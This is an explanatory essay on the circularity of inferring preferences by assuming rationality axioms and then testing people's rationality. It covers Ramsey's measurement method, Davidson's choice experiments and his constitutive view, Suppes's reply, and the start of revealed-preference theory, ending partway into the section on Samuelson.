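# Inferring preferences by assuming rationality, and what this does to tests of rationality

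## How preferences are inferred from choices, and where the circle arises

Decision theory studies how people choose, how they ought to choose, and what their choices reveal about what they believe and want. The economists, psychologists and philosophers who use it cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from what a person chooses or says she would choose. In doing so, they usually assume that her preferences are rational in the thin sense of forming a consistent order. Many of the same researchers also want to find out whether people are rational in this sense, which is hard to do using preferences inferred by assuming that they are.

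Suppose an observer offers a woman a choice between A and B, and she takes A. He then offers her B or C, and she takes B. He writes down that she prefers A to C, though he has never offered her that pair.

He has seen choice data, a record of which option she took from each set of available options, and it has two entries. He has written down a preference, a comparative attitude that ranks one option above another. Whether a preference is more than a pattern of choice is disputed. Many economists work with "revealed preference", on which preferences merely represent what a person chooses or would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains the choice. On that view, even the two entries need some interpreting. Economists too, according to *Rationality,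 Preferences, and Utility Theory*, regard choice as the joint product of physical constraints, beliefs and preferences. A woman who took A because she thought B had sold out has therefore revealed very little about how she ranks the two.

The comparison of A with C comes from transitivity, the axiom that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It is usually paired with completeness, the axiom that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a choice, completeness holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose. An experimenter who makes every subject pick one of two options will get a complete record, whatever the subjects think of the options. Completeness is a strong requirement if a preference is a judgment, because a reasonable person might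 have no view on some comparisons. The encyclopedia's example is comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

If preferences over a finite set of options satisfy both axioms, one can assign each option a number so that a preferred option gets a higher number and equally good options get the same number. This assignment is called a utility function. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would work for the woman's supposed ranking, and so would 100, 7 and 0, because only their order matters.

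To get numbers that also measure how much she prefers one thing to another, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned in 1944 to lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. They added two axioms. Continuity is the axiom that if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence is the axiom that a shared component makes no difference: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery with some chance of A, and C otherwise, to a lottery with the same chance of B, and C otherwise. They proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

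EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … ,

where each outcome's utility counts in proportion to its probability. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in just those two respects.

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a utility function. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a version that also yields a probability function representing the agent's beliefs. These theorems apply only to preferences that obey the axioms, so anyone who uses one to measure a person's utilities has to establish in some other way that her preferences obey them, or assume it.

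### The circle

Let D be the choice data, P the preferences the observer infers, and X the axioms he relies on. The circle can then be stated as a short argument.

1. The observer infers P from D by a method that assumes that P obeys X.
2. So P obeys X, whatever the agent is like.
3. A result that would have come out the same whether or not the agent is rational is no evidence that she is.
4. So P's obeying X is no evidence that she is rational.

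The inferred preferences obey X with probability 1 whether or not the agent is rational. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so by Bayes' theorem, observing that the preferences obey X doesn't change the odds that she is rational. If the woman had made both choices by tossing a coin, she would have had a one in four chance of taking A and then B, and the observer would have inferred the same ranking from those choices.

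The argument is sound, but it concerns only a property of P. It leaves open whether any P that obeys X fits D. That depends on the choices, and the method does not settle it in advance.

A person's choices test transitivity only if some possible pattern of choices would violate it. One choice between A and B and one between B and C can come out in four ways, and each fits some ranking of the three options, so these two choices don't test transitivity. Adding a choice between A and C gives eight possible patterns. Six of them each match one of the six possible rankings. The other two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. No ranking fits a cycle, so the three choices together do test transitivity.

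Someone who chooses by tossing a coin will pass the three-option test by luck three times in four. With five options, there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible records of choices, only 120 of which fit a ranking, so the chance of passing by luck falls to about 12 percent. Statisticians call a model overidentified when there are more observations than are needed to fix its unknown quantities, because the surplus can contradict the model. Without that surplus, inferring preferences is circular because the choices can't contradict the assumption that the person is rational.

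Passing such a test shows only that an agent with transitive preferences could have made these choices. For example, someone who always took the option that came first alphabetically would pass every time.

### Three ways an axiom enters an inference

The observer used transitivity to infer a comparison he had not seen. He can also use axioms to set the scale on which he measures utility or probability, and to justify discarding choices that do not fit. The circularity does more harm in some of these uses than in others.

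The observer can safely infer a missing comparison if he treats it as a prediction, since he can still offer her A and C and turn out to be wrong. He can also do so if he only needs a working guess at what she would like. But he makes a mistake if he lists the inferred comparison with the observed ones and concludes from the list that her preferences are consistent.

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, describe how a person might mistake his own preferences by assuming that they are transitive. A Mr Johnson cannot decide between A and C because they differ in too many respects. His analyst invents another alternative, B, such that Johnson is comfortable saying that he prefers A to B and B to C. If Johnson also thinks that his preferences should be transitive, he may conclude that deep down he prefers A to C. Bell and colleagues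 warn that he might have been "led by magic mirrors" into believing this, and they suggest trying the trick in reverse, with an alternative D such that Johnson prefers C to D and D to A. If that also works, his four comfortable judgements form a cycle, and transitivity implies both that he prefers A to C and that he prefers C to A. An analyst who stops after the first two judgements will miss this contradiction, and Johnson's preference for A will seem clear and consistent.

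The representation theorems let an observer fix a utility scale. In an example, again from the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The observer sets the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. He then asks her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would make a lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. She answers three quarters, so he concludes that Bangkok has a utility of ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

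The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints is a convention. Had he chosen 1 and 5, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, and nothing else would have changed. The assumption that she values a lottery at its expected utility is a substantive claim about her, but no answer strictly between 0 and 1 could have contradicted it. If she had said one tenth, he would have written down 0.1. Because there is one question and one unknown, he can fit a utility to any such answer, whether or not she values lotteries this way.

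A second question makes the assumption testable. By independence, if Bangkok is exactly as good as the lottery, then mixing each of them half and half with Amsterdam should leave the two mixtures equally good. If she treats a lottery over lotteries as the equivalent simple lottery, she should therefore be indifferent between a one-half chance of Bangkok and a three-eighths chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative in both cases, since each has an expected utility of ⅜. If she is not indifferent, no utility function fits both answers.

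The same holds for beliefs. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the gambles she prefers. Buchak's *Decision Theory*, a survey for philosophers, illustrates the method with a coin. A subject wants a prize and cares how the coin lands only because it decides whether she wins. If she is indifferent between winning on heads and winning on tails, she believes in each to degree 0.5. If she would rather win on heads, she thinks heads is more likely. Any single answer can be interpreted as showing what she believes. Ramsey assumed that his subject's preferences conformed to the axioms in order to find out what she believed and wanted; he was not testing whether they did. This is unobjectionable as measurement, provided nobody later cites the resulting probabilities as evidence of how coherent her beliefs are.

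Discarding choices is the most troublesome of the three. If the observer offers the woman A or C after all, and she takes C, her three choices form a cycle. He might decide that the last choice was a slip, discard it and keep the ranking A, B, C. But discarding her choice of A over B would have given B, C, A, and discarding B over C would have given C, A, B, so any of the options can come top. Transitivity implies that the three choices are inconsistent, but it gives no reason to discard one rather than another.

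Health economists ask members of the public to value states of health, and regularly have to decide whether to exclude answers that look absurd. In one common method, respondents say how much length of life they would give up to avoid a given state. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, which used such valuations for England, excluded 84 respondents whose answers the researchers judged implausible. Of these, 23 had given the same value to all ten states they saw. The other 61 had valued the worst state that the questionnaire can describe no lower than the mildest state in their set. All 912 people in the final data put the worst state below the mildest, because anyone who did not had been excluded. The exclusion may well be sensible for setting health values, but the cleaned data are not evidence that the public values health consistently.

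The effect of these exclusions on the estimates varies widely. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian survey of 161 people, tested whether respondents preferred more of a good thing to less, and 91 percent did. Refitting the model without those who failed gave the same estimates, and the researchers kept everyone in. In *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, dropping the few respondents who failed a test of logical consistency also made a negligible difference. But dropping the "non-traders", who chose the same scenario every time, raised the predicted health values in several versions of the task by 0.14 on average, on a scale where 1 is full health. A person who refuses every trade may still have transitive preferences and lack only the rate of exchange that the method is built to estimate, so removing her makes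 the method look more widely applicable than it is.

It is also far from clear that the people who fail these tests are irrational. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 respondents chose an option that was plainly worse than the alternative. One of them chose the more expensive programme because it cost less, they said, which looks like carelessness. Most of the eight gave detailed explanations that the researchers could not call irrational. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, had respondents think aloud while they chose. They found that the standard tests labelled some people irrational even though their spoken reasoning made good sense, often because they had read extra information into the options. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, had already argued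 against routine deletion, and asked in their subtitle whether researchers who do it are investigating preferences or imposing them. Discarding responses is harmless for estimating preferences when the results are much the same with and without them, which a researcher can know only by running the analysis both ways. But it always compromises a test of whether people are rational, because it removes the choices that could have shown they are not.

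An observer may also keep every choice and impose consistency later. Nishimura (2013) devised a rule, the "transitive core", that derives a consistent order of what is better or worse for a person from preferences that are not transitive. He wanted a guide to welfare for people whose preferences are inconsistent. Because the rule itself produces the consistency, its output alone doesn't show how consistent the person's preferences were.

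### Three uses of the same axioms

Whether the circle matters depends on what someone uses the axioms for. Buchak distinguishes three uses. In the normative use, the axioms determine what an agent's preferences ought to be like. In the interpretive use, they are assumptions for working out what she believes and wants. In the descriptive use, they are a hypothesis about how agents in fact choose. The formulas can be identical in all three. The article *Norms and Descriptions* argues that no obvious feature of an expected utility theory makes it normative or descriptive, and that the difference lies in how people use it.

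The woman in the earlier example chose A over B, B over C and then C over A, which raises the question of how to interpret her last choice.

If a theorist uses the axioms as norms, a person whose choices violate transitivity is at fault, assuming that her choices express her preferences. She ought to revise her preferences, and the best-known argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades, each of which she would accept, that leaves her with what she started with but less money. Her choices are not evidence against transitivity, because violating a norm does not show that the norm is wrong. The norm also does not determine which preference she should give up. On its most common formulation, any revision that makes the whole set consistent is enough.

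When the axioms are used interpretively, the last choice raises the question of how to interpret her preferences. Buchak's example is someone who generally gets up at seven to go for a run but occasionally sleeps through the alarm. We would say that this person prefers to exercise in the morning. The interpreter finds the closest set of preferences that obeys the axioms, infers the agent's beliefs and desires from it, and attributes the remaining choices to carelessness, confusion or weakness of will. This works well for the runner, because there are many mornings and few lapses. It doesn't settle how to interpret the three choices, because three different rankings each fit all but one of them. Buchak allows "closest" to depend on other things, such as what the agent says or would endorse in a clear-headed moment. These could help the interpreter decide between the rankings, but they lie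 outside the choice data.

This version of the interpretive use is also somewhat less circular. Buchak calls its assumption of rationality weak because the agent need only more or less follow the axioms. The preferences of the agent's idealised counterpart are consistent by construction, but the construction doesn't settle how far they are from her actual choices. An interpreter who reports how many choices he had to set aside is therefore reporting something he could not have known beforehand. It is also possible that no consistent set of preferences comes close to her choices, in which case he has to conclude that she is unintelligible to him.

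In the descriptive use, her choice of C is evidence against a hypothesis. One such choice is weak evidence, since she may have made a mistake, but if the pattern persists, the theory has to change. Much of the experimental literature on choice reports such findings. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) reviewed several decades of it in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* and concluded that people violate the consistency principles in systematic and often quite reasonable ways.

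In the most famous case, which concerns independence, the economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also asked them to choose between an 11 percent chance of one million and a 10 percent chance of five million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. Removing an 89 percent chance of one million from both options in the first choice gives the second, so by independence people should choose the same way in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an experiment in which 17 of 29 subjects made the combination of choices that independence rules out. This test is not circular, because the experimenters did not need to assume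 independence to record the choices, and the subjects could have satisfied it.

The result contradicts independence only if we also assume that the subjects believed the stated probabilities and that sums of money describe the outcomes completely. Someone who would feel much worse about getting nothing after turning down a certain million might say that "nothing" is a different outcome in the two cases. Buchak observes that descriptive theorists have mostly responded to such findings by abandoning expected utility and looking for formulas that predict better, while interpretive theorists have kept it and allowed more complicated descriptions of the outcomes.

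These habits reflect different opinions about what the axioms are. One view is that they are part of the meaning of "prefers", so a creature whose choices always cycled would have no preferences. The philosopher Donald Davidson moved towards this view after he began to doubt what his own experiments on choice had tested. A second view is that the axioms are testable claims about choices, which economists check, for instance, against what people buy at different prices and budgets. A third is that they are standards for judging preferences, so people can have preferences that fall short of them.

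The three views disagree about how options may be described and how to tell an error from an intransitive preference. If taking C when the alternative is A counts as a different option from taking C when the alternative is B, the woman's three choices contain no cycle. If she took C by mistake, her choices contain a cycle but her preferences may not.

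## The view that the axioms are part of what preferring means

Davidson set out his case for the first view in two papers, "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974) and "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976), both collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In the 1950s he ran experiments to test whether people choose as expected utility theory predicts. Twenty years later he doubted that anyone had a clear idea of what result would show that they don't.

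On this view the axioms are constitutive of preference, meaning that the concept of preference applies only to creatures that largely satisfy them. A researcher has to find a more or less transitive pattern to identify someone's preferences at all, so he cannot identify the preferences first and then discover that they are more or less transitive.

### One wager, two unknowns

The trouble began with Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee's article "An Experimental Measurement of Utility". They offered people wagers and calculated from their answers how much various sums of money were worth to them, assuming that they knew the probabilities, for instance that a coin has a one in two chance of landing heads. Earlier experimenters had used the same sort of wager to calculate the probabilities their subjects had in mind, by assuming that the value of money rises in proportion to the amount. Davidson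 was struck that Mosteller and Nogee knew this and did not seem worried.

Suppose a man says that $4 for certain is exactly as good as a ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. If nothing has a utility of 0 and p is the probability he gives to heads, his answer amounts to

u($4) = p × u($10).

Suppose a man is indifferent between $4 for certain and a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. An experimenter who assumes that the probability of heads is ½ will conclude that $4 is worth half as much to him as $10, so each extra dollar means less to him than the one before. An experimenter who assumes that utility is proportional to money will conclude that he gives heads a probability of only 0.4. Both conclusions fit his answer, because it provides one equation with two unknowns. Asking about more sums of money on the same coin does not help, because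 each new equation adds a new unknown utility.

Mosteller and Nogee, who had apparently not read Ramsey, mentioned in a footnote that he had written on the subject. The footnote led Davidson to read Ramsey, and he saw that Ramsey's way of measuring belief by gambles had already solved the problem.

### How Ramsey measured both

Ramsey's first step, as in the earlier example of the coin, is to find an event that the agent thinks as likely to happen as not, without knowing how much she values anything. In Davidson's example the event is rain. Option 1 pays her $1,000 if it rains and gives her a kick if it doesn't. Option 2 gives her the kick if it rains and the $1,000 if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between the options, then, with p as her probability of rain,

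p u($1,000) + (1 − p) u(kick) = p u(kick) + (1 − p) u($1,000),

which rearranges to

(2p − 1)(u($1,000) − u(kick)) = 0.

She prefers the money to the kick, so the second factor is not zero and p must be ½. The method works because the two utilities drop out.

The step relies on completeness, since she has to be able to compare the two options. It also relies on the expected utility rule, and therefore on independence, which requires that what the $1,000 contributes to an option not depend on what she would have got had the weather been different. As with the coin, she must not care about the rain for its own sake. Her answer must also be the same whatever the prizes are. If she is indifferent when the stakes are $1,000 and a kick, she must also be indifferent when they are a holiday and a parking fine. Ramsey made this last condition an axiom, but an experimenter can check it by changing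 the prizes.

The second step uses the even-odds event to measure value. The experimenter assigns $0 a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, then looks for a sum that she finds as good as a bet paying $1,000 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If that sum is $400, it has a utility of ½, because the odds are even. He then looks for the midpoint in value between $0 and $400, which might be $150, and between $400 and $1,000, which might be $650. These have utilities of ¼ and ¾, and he can keep halving the intervals for as long as she is willing to answer.

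He assumes continuity when he supposes that some sum always lies exactly halfway. Transitivity lets him put the separate answers on a single scale. Independence lets him replace an outcome in a bet with another that she finds equally good and expect the bet's value to stay the same. Together, the assumptions have a consequence that she could contradict. An even-odds bet between $150 and $650 should be worth (¼ + ¾)/2 = ½, so she should find it exactly as good as $400. If she finds the bet as good as $350 instead, and prefers more money to less, no utility function fits all four of her answers.

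In the third step, the experimenter uses these values to measure how likely she thinks other events are. Suppose she finds a ticket that pays $1,000 if a certain candidate wins an election exactly as good as $150. Her probability that the candidate wins is then ¼. In general, if she is indifferent between X for certain and a bet that gives A if the event happens and D if it doesn't,

p = (u(X) − u(D)) / (u(A) − u(D)).

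This again assumes that she values bets at their expected utility, and that her probability for an event does not depend on the size of the prize. A second ticket, which pays $1,000 if the candidate does not win, provides a check. She should find it as good as $650, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Someone who distrusts bets on elections might put a low price on both tickets, and then no probability would fit both prices.

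Ramsey does not need to assume the agent's probabilities or utilities. He does need to assume that her preferences follow a certain pattern, and her answers to enough questions can violate it. Davidson pointed out how much must be true before the method can assign even one number. There must be an event that she treats as having even odds, whichever two outcomes depend on it. On this theory, saying that she thinks one event likelier than another therefore commits us to a very strong claim about how she would choose in general.

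### The Stanford experiments

Davidson set out to test the theory with Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. In *Memories of Donald Davidson*, Suppes recalls that neither he nor Davidson had run an experiment before they began planning the work in 1953 or 1954.

They soon met practical difficulties, which Harnay and Rème describe in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017). The method needs an event whose outcomes subjects consider equally likely, so the team used a special die with nonsense syllables. But subjects grew attached to particular syllables, especially if the same one came up three times in a row. They also became optimistic after a run of wins and pessimistic after a run of losses, which affected their later choices. In response, the team postponed the payoffs, used three dice instead of one, and changed the die after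 every toss.

The team treated these problems as ordinary nuisances. Once it had decided what behaviour would count as preferring A to B, decision theory became, in Davidson's words, "a powerful empirical theory, eminently testable, and palpably false". The experimenters settled for an interpretation that made the theory look roughly true over a very limited set of options. When something failed to fit, they had plenty of possible explanations. The subject might not have regarded B alongside A as the same option as B alongside C, or he might have thought that the coin's chance of landing heads had changed after five throws.

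Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak ran an experiment to compare Ramsey's scale of utility with a second one. The second scale adapted an assumption from the psychology of perception, that the more two sounds differ in loudness to a listener, the more reliably he will say which is louder. Applied to value, this means that a person who takes A over B nine times in ten has a stronger preference than one who takes it six times in ten. Davidson called the results "inscrutable". He also asked the harder question of what anyone should have said if the two scales had clearly disagreed. Neither is obviously the true measure of utility, and a researcher could blame one of the scales as easily as the theory.

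Davidson also began to wonder whether the questions were changing people's preferences. Ramsey's theory describes a person's attitudes at a single moment, and it predicts nothing unless those attitudes stay the same while the experimenter measures them. With Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson had subjects choose between every pair in a small set of options, then face the same pairs again in repeated sessions. The options were too complicated for subjects to remember their earlier choices. Nobody received a payoff until the end, so there was no reward to learn from. The experimenters counted the cycles in each session.

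The cycles gradually disappeared. After six sessions every subject was almost perfectly consistent, although the subjects had done nothing but answer questions. To Davidson's surprise, there were almost no cycles when he pooled each subject's choices over all the sessions and counted the option she had chosen most often from each pair as her real preference. It seemed to him that each subject had had consistent values from the start and had become better at acting on them. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

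### Testing the theory or testing the criterion

Davidson concluded that one can take such experiments as tests of whether decision theory is true. He thought it "at least as plausible" to assume the theory is true and take them as tests of a criterion of preference.

In his own data, the subjects' preferences in the first session were not transitive if a person prefers whatever she takes on a single occasion, but nearly all their preferences were transitive if she prefers whatever she takes most often. Two researchers could agree about every choice the subjects made and still disagree about what the experiment showed. One who is sure of the first criterion will say that it refuted transitivity, while one who is sure of transitivity will say that it showed the second criterion to be better.

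It would be a mistake to infer that the experiment could not have gone against the theory. The second criterion makes no mention of transitivity, and the pooled choices could easily have come out cyclic. If there were six options and a coin toss had settled each pair, only 720 of the 32,768 possible records would fit a ranking, or about 2 percent. The average record would contain five cycles among its 20 sets of three options. Pooling also does nothing to hide a stable cycle. If a woman took A over B, B over C and C over A four times in five each, counting majorities would strip out the exceptions and leave the cycle in plain view. (A pooled cycle would not have been conclusive, since it can also come from a person whose ranking changes between sessions, which later statistical models allow for.)

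So the finding had empirical content. But even if the second criterion had failed, a determined theorist could have kept transitivity by trying a third. This weakens the evidence only if he would have done so. A theorist who commits in advance to measuring preference by majority choice, and to accepting the result, has a test of transitivity that is not circular.

The result does not show that the values were there from the start. The subjects were nearly consistent by the later sessions, and those sessions count towards the majorities. If a subject had answered at random in the first two sessions and kept to one ranking in the last four, most of her pooled choices on every pair would have matched that ranking, even though she began with no preferences. Pooling only the early sessions would help separate the two explanations. If subjects had stable values from the start, cycles should become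 rarer as more early sessions are pooled. If they formed their values along the way, the early majorities should contain nearly as many cycles as single sessions.

### The comparison with length

Davidson defends siding with the theory when a criterion fails by analogy with physical measurement, an argument he developed most fully in "Mental Events" (1970). Measuring length requires a transitive relation, "longer than", and a test for it, such as laying two rods side by side to see which sticks out. If "longer than" is transitive and the test is reliable, no three rods will ever pass the test in a circle, with a sticking out beyond b, b beyond c, and c beyond a.

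Suppose somebody seems to observe three rods, the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. He could say that "longer than" is not transitive, but it is unclear what he could then mean by assigning a number to a rod's length. He could say that the test is a bad one, but it is unclear what he thought "longer" meant. Or he could say that the rods are not rigid and changed between comparisons. Davidson thought that none of these answers is forced on us. The principles support each other, and together they partly constitute the idea of a system of rigid objects.

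We can respond in the same three ways to the woman whose three choices formed a cycle. Her preferences may not be transitive, her choices may be a poor guide to her preferences, or she may have changed her mind between the second choice and the third, as a rod might stretch. In 1976 Davidson said that we must strain to interpret "longer than" and "preferred to" so that both are transitive.

Davidson's analogy holds for measurement, since no utility function can fit a cycle of preferences. But cyclic preferences may still be preferences even though they have no utility scale. Suppose that among three tennis players, the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first. No set of strength ratings can fit all three results, yet the first player still usually beats the second. A critic of Davidson can say that preferring is likewise a relation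 between two things, and that such relations need not form a ranking.

A defender could answer that preferences are supposed to explain choices, and that cyclic preferences do this badly. If the woman were offered all three options at once, she would prefer another option to whichever one she chose. This is a real problem, but her preferences can still explain all three of the choices she has actually made.

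Another difference is that circles of choices turn up often, including in Davidson's own first sessions, while circles of rods don't. If a circle of rods did turn up, a physicist could fall back on many other ways of measuring length. Davidson conceded that the case of preference is "not as extreme" as that of weight. He thought it hard even to describe an experiment that would persuade us that "heavier than" is not transitive.

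### Charity, and how much of it interpretation needs

Davidson's second reason concerned how experimenters interpret words and choices. The subjects in his experiments learned what the options were from a description in words. The psychologist Ward Edwards had shown why this matters by testing whether people's preferences reversed when he reversed the order in which a wager's gains and losses were stated. Davidson asked how an experimenter can know what the words mean to the subject. Even if a man just points at an apple, an observer who records that he chose the apple has assumed that he intended to point at it, that he meant the pointing to show his choice, and that he believed it was an apple.

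Interpreting speech raises the same problem as the wager. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, and at first the interpreter knows neither. Ramsey had found a way to fix one unknown while measuring the other. Davidson's counterpart is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely consistent and right, by the interpreter's own standards. Suppose a visitor says "It's raining" and puts on dark glasses whenever the sun comes out. He might be wrong about the weather every time, but it is far more likely that he has learned the wrong word. The introduction to the Argumenta collection notes that Davidson later divided the principle into correspondence and coherence. Under correspondence, the interpreter treats most of the speaker's beliefs as true. Under coherence, which covers transitivity, he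 treats the speaker as largely rational.

Davidson argues for charity on the grounds that we have to find someone mostly consistent before we can accuse her of any particular inconsistency, because too much confusion "leaves nothing to be confused about". He used a similar argument against the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had treated rationality as a trait that only some people have, and had used it as a premise in explaining what they do. Davidson replied that people without the trait also act for reasons, and that we have to work out what those reasons are before we can call them bad.

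He added that the assumption of rationality contributes little to the predictive power of such explanations. If we learn that President Ford compromised on an energy bill to win favour with the voters, we learn a good deal about what to expect of Ford but almost nothing about what to expect of everyone else. This seems right, but it shows only that most of the information lies in the particular desires and beliefs, and the axioms still add some. If Ford prefers one bill to a second and the second to a third, transitivity predicts that he will choose the first over the third, and he might not.

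Davidson held that interpretation requires "a large degree of rationality and consistency". This requirement applies to a person's attitudes as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any single axiom holds in any single case. Suppose a woman ranks ten options and chooses in line with her ranking in all 45 pairs except one, where she takes her sixth favourite over her fourth. Exactly one of the 120 possible sets of three options then forms a cycle. She is still as consistent as any interpreter could ask, and she has the background of coherent attitudes that Davidson says is needed. Nothing he says about that background implies that the cycle is only apparent.

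Yet Davidson also did not think we could clearly say what should convince us that a man, at one time and without changing his mind, preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. This claim is about one set of three options, and it doesn't follow from the need for consistency overall. It rests instead on the fact that choices take time, so a change of mind could always explain the cycle. But if we can never be sure that three choices express the preferences of a single moment, we can't be sure of it when the choices are consistent, either.

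Davidson denied holding that decision theory is analytic (true by definition), or that it states part of what we mean by "prefers", because he did not understand such claims. He called his point "sceptical, and relative". The common summary of his position, that transitivity is part of the meaning of the word, is therefore stronger than what he was willing to assert. In *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, Stueber (2019), who is sympathetic to him, calls him "frustratingly ambiguous" about what the constitutive role of rationality is.

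His later work on irrationality fits the weaker reading better. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he accepted that people deceive themselves and act against their own best judgement, and he tried to explain how a largely rational mind could do so. He proposed that a mind contains partly separate structures of belief and desire, and that something in one can cause an attitude in another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives his example, in which I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you develop a craving to see it. My desire has caused your craving, but it is not your reason for having it. Davidson thought the same could happen within one mind. An interpreter who allows for that has no general reason to refuse to attribute a cycle of preferences.

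On the weaker reading, a creature has preferences only if its attitudes are mostly consistent, so it is not a discovery that people's preferences are mostly consistent. Whether a given creature has preferences at all is then an empirical question, and it may have none. Davidson accepted this consequence, writing that to the extent that we fail to find a coherent pattern in what others think and do, we give up the chance of treating them as persons.

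### Lewis and Dennett

David Lewis also held a version of the view. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One constraint is that the beliefs and desires attributed to Karl should give him good reason to behave as he does. Lewis regarded decision theory as a tidy statement of our common-sense understanding of belief, desire and choice. For Lewis, Karl's beliefs and desires are the states that behave nearly enough as that understanding describes, so he, like Davidson, left room for exceptions.

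Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, dispute an argument, associated with both men, that uses the representation theorems to help show that such an interpreter could succeed. Davidson himself saw one limit to the theorems. They derive beliefs and desires from preferences between options, so they do not help anyone who has seen only Karl's arm move and needs to know which options he was choosing between.

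Daniel Dennett emphasized prediction. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires, in the only sense he thought worth having. The strategy also relies on assuming rationality, but its predictions can be checked. A chess player who assumes that his opponent will see the threat to her queen finds out on her next move whether she did.

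### Suppes's reply

Suppes ran the early experiments with Davidson but drew nearly the opposite lesson from them. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) discusses Davidson's example of a man who takes an apple rather than a pear. The man may prefer what is on his left, what is red, what he saw first, or what he thinks is more expensive. Davidson held that repeated tests can make some of these readings more plausible, but that we would still have to know what the man counts as repeating the same choice. He concluded that a theory of choice has to include a theory of what people mean by their words.

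Suppes replied that this is "a standard problem of experimental design" and not special to agents. A physicist who thinks that a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber, a device that makes their tracks visible, also has to rule out other causes. Researchers who study which foods or sugar solutions animals like have to rule out the effects of position and colour, and they do so without using words. If Davidson were right, Suppes argued, these researchers could draw no definite conclusions about what animals prefer. Suppes also saw no need for a complete theory that interprets the instructions to the subject, since physicists manage without a complete theory of what they do when they set up their apparatus. He doubted that talk was the right place to look, because people often cannot come close to explaining their most important decisions adequately.

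Davidson replied to Suppes in the same volume, and his essays of the 1970s already suggest an answer. In physics, the theory determines whether two experiments have the same conditions. But when a person chooses, it matters whether she sees two situations as the same, and this is one of the attitudes the experimenter is trying to discover. Swapping the positions of the apple and the pear rules out a preference for the left only if she regards the swapped choice as the same choice. The experimenter has to assume that she does, so he has to assume some order in her attitudes before he can find any.

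This answer identifies a real difference between people and particles, but it doesn't show that tests of transitivity presuppose transitivity. Suppose a researcher repeatedly offers a monkey an apple and a pear, randomizing their positions, and the monkey takes the apple nine times in ten, whichever side it is on. The researcher does the same with a pear and a banana, and then with a banana and an apple. He assumes that the monkey's tastes hold steady over the trials and that it treats one apple much like another. Davidson could fairly call that an assumption of rationality. But the monkey could satisfy it and still choose intransitively, taking the apple over the pear, the pear over the banana, and the banana over the apple, nine times in ten each.

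## The view that the axioms are testable claims about choices

The researcher can test the monkey by asking whether any transitive preferences would have produced the choices he recorded, without first finding out what it prefers. This is the standard question among economists who study what people buy, and it provides the strongest reply to the argument that testing rationality is circular.

The reasoning was circular because the observer used X to infer one set of preferences P from the data D. The economist can test whether the buyer has preferences that obey X without first inferring what they are. He searches D for a pattern that no set of preferences obeying X could produce. If he finds such a pattern, he has refuted the hypothesis that the buyer has preferences of this kind.

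### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that utility explained behaviour only in a circular sense once economists had stopped treating it as a psychological quantity. He proposed to start from purchases instead. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. Samuelson's condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that none of her other purchases reveals the opposite preference between the same two bundles.

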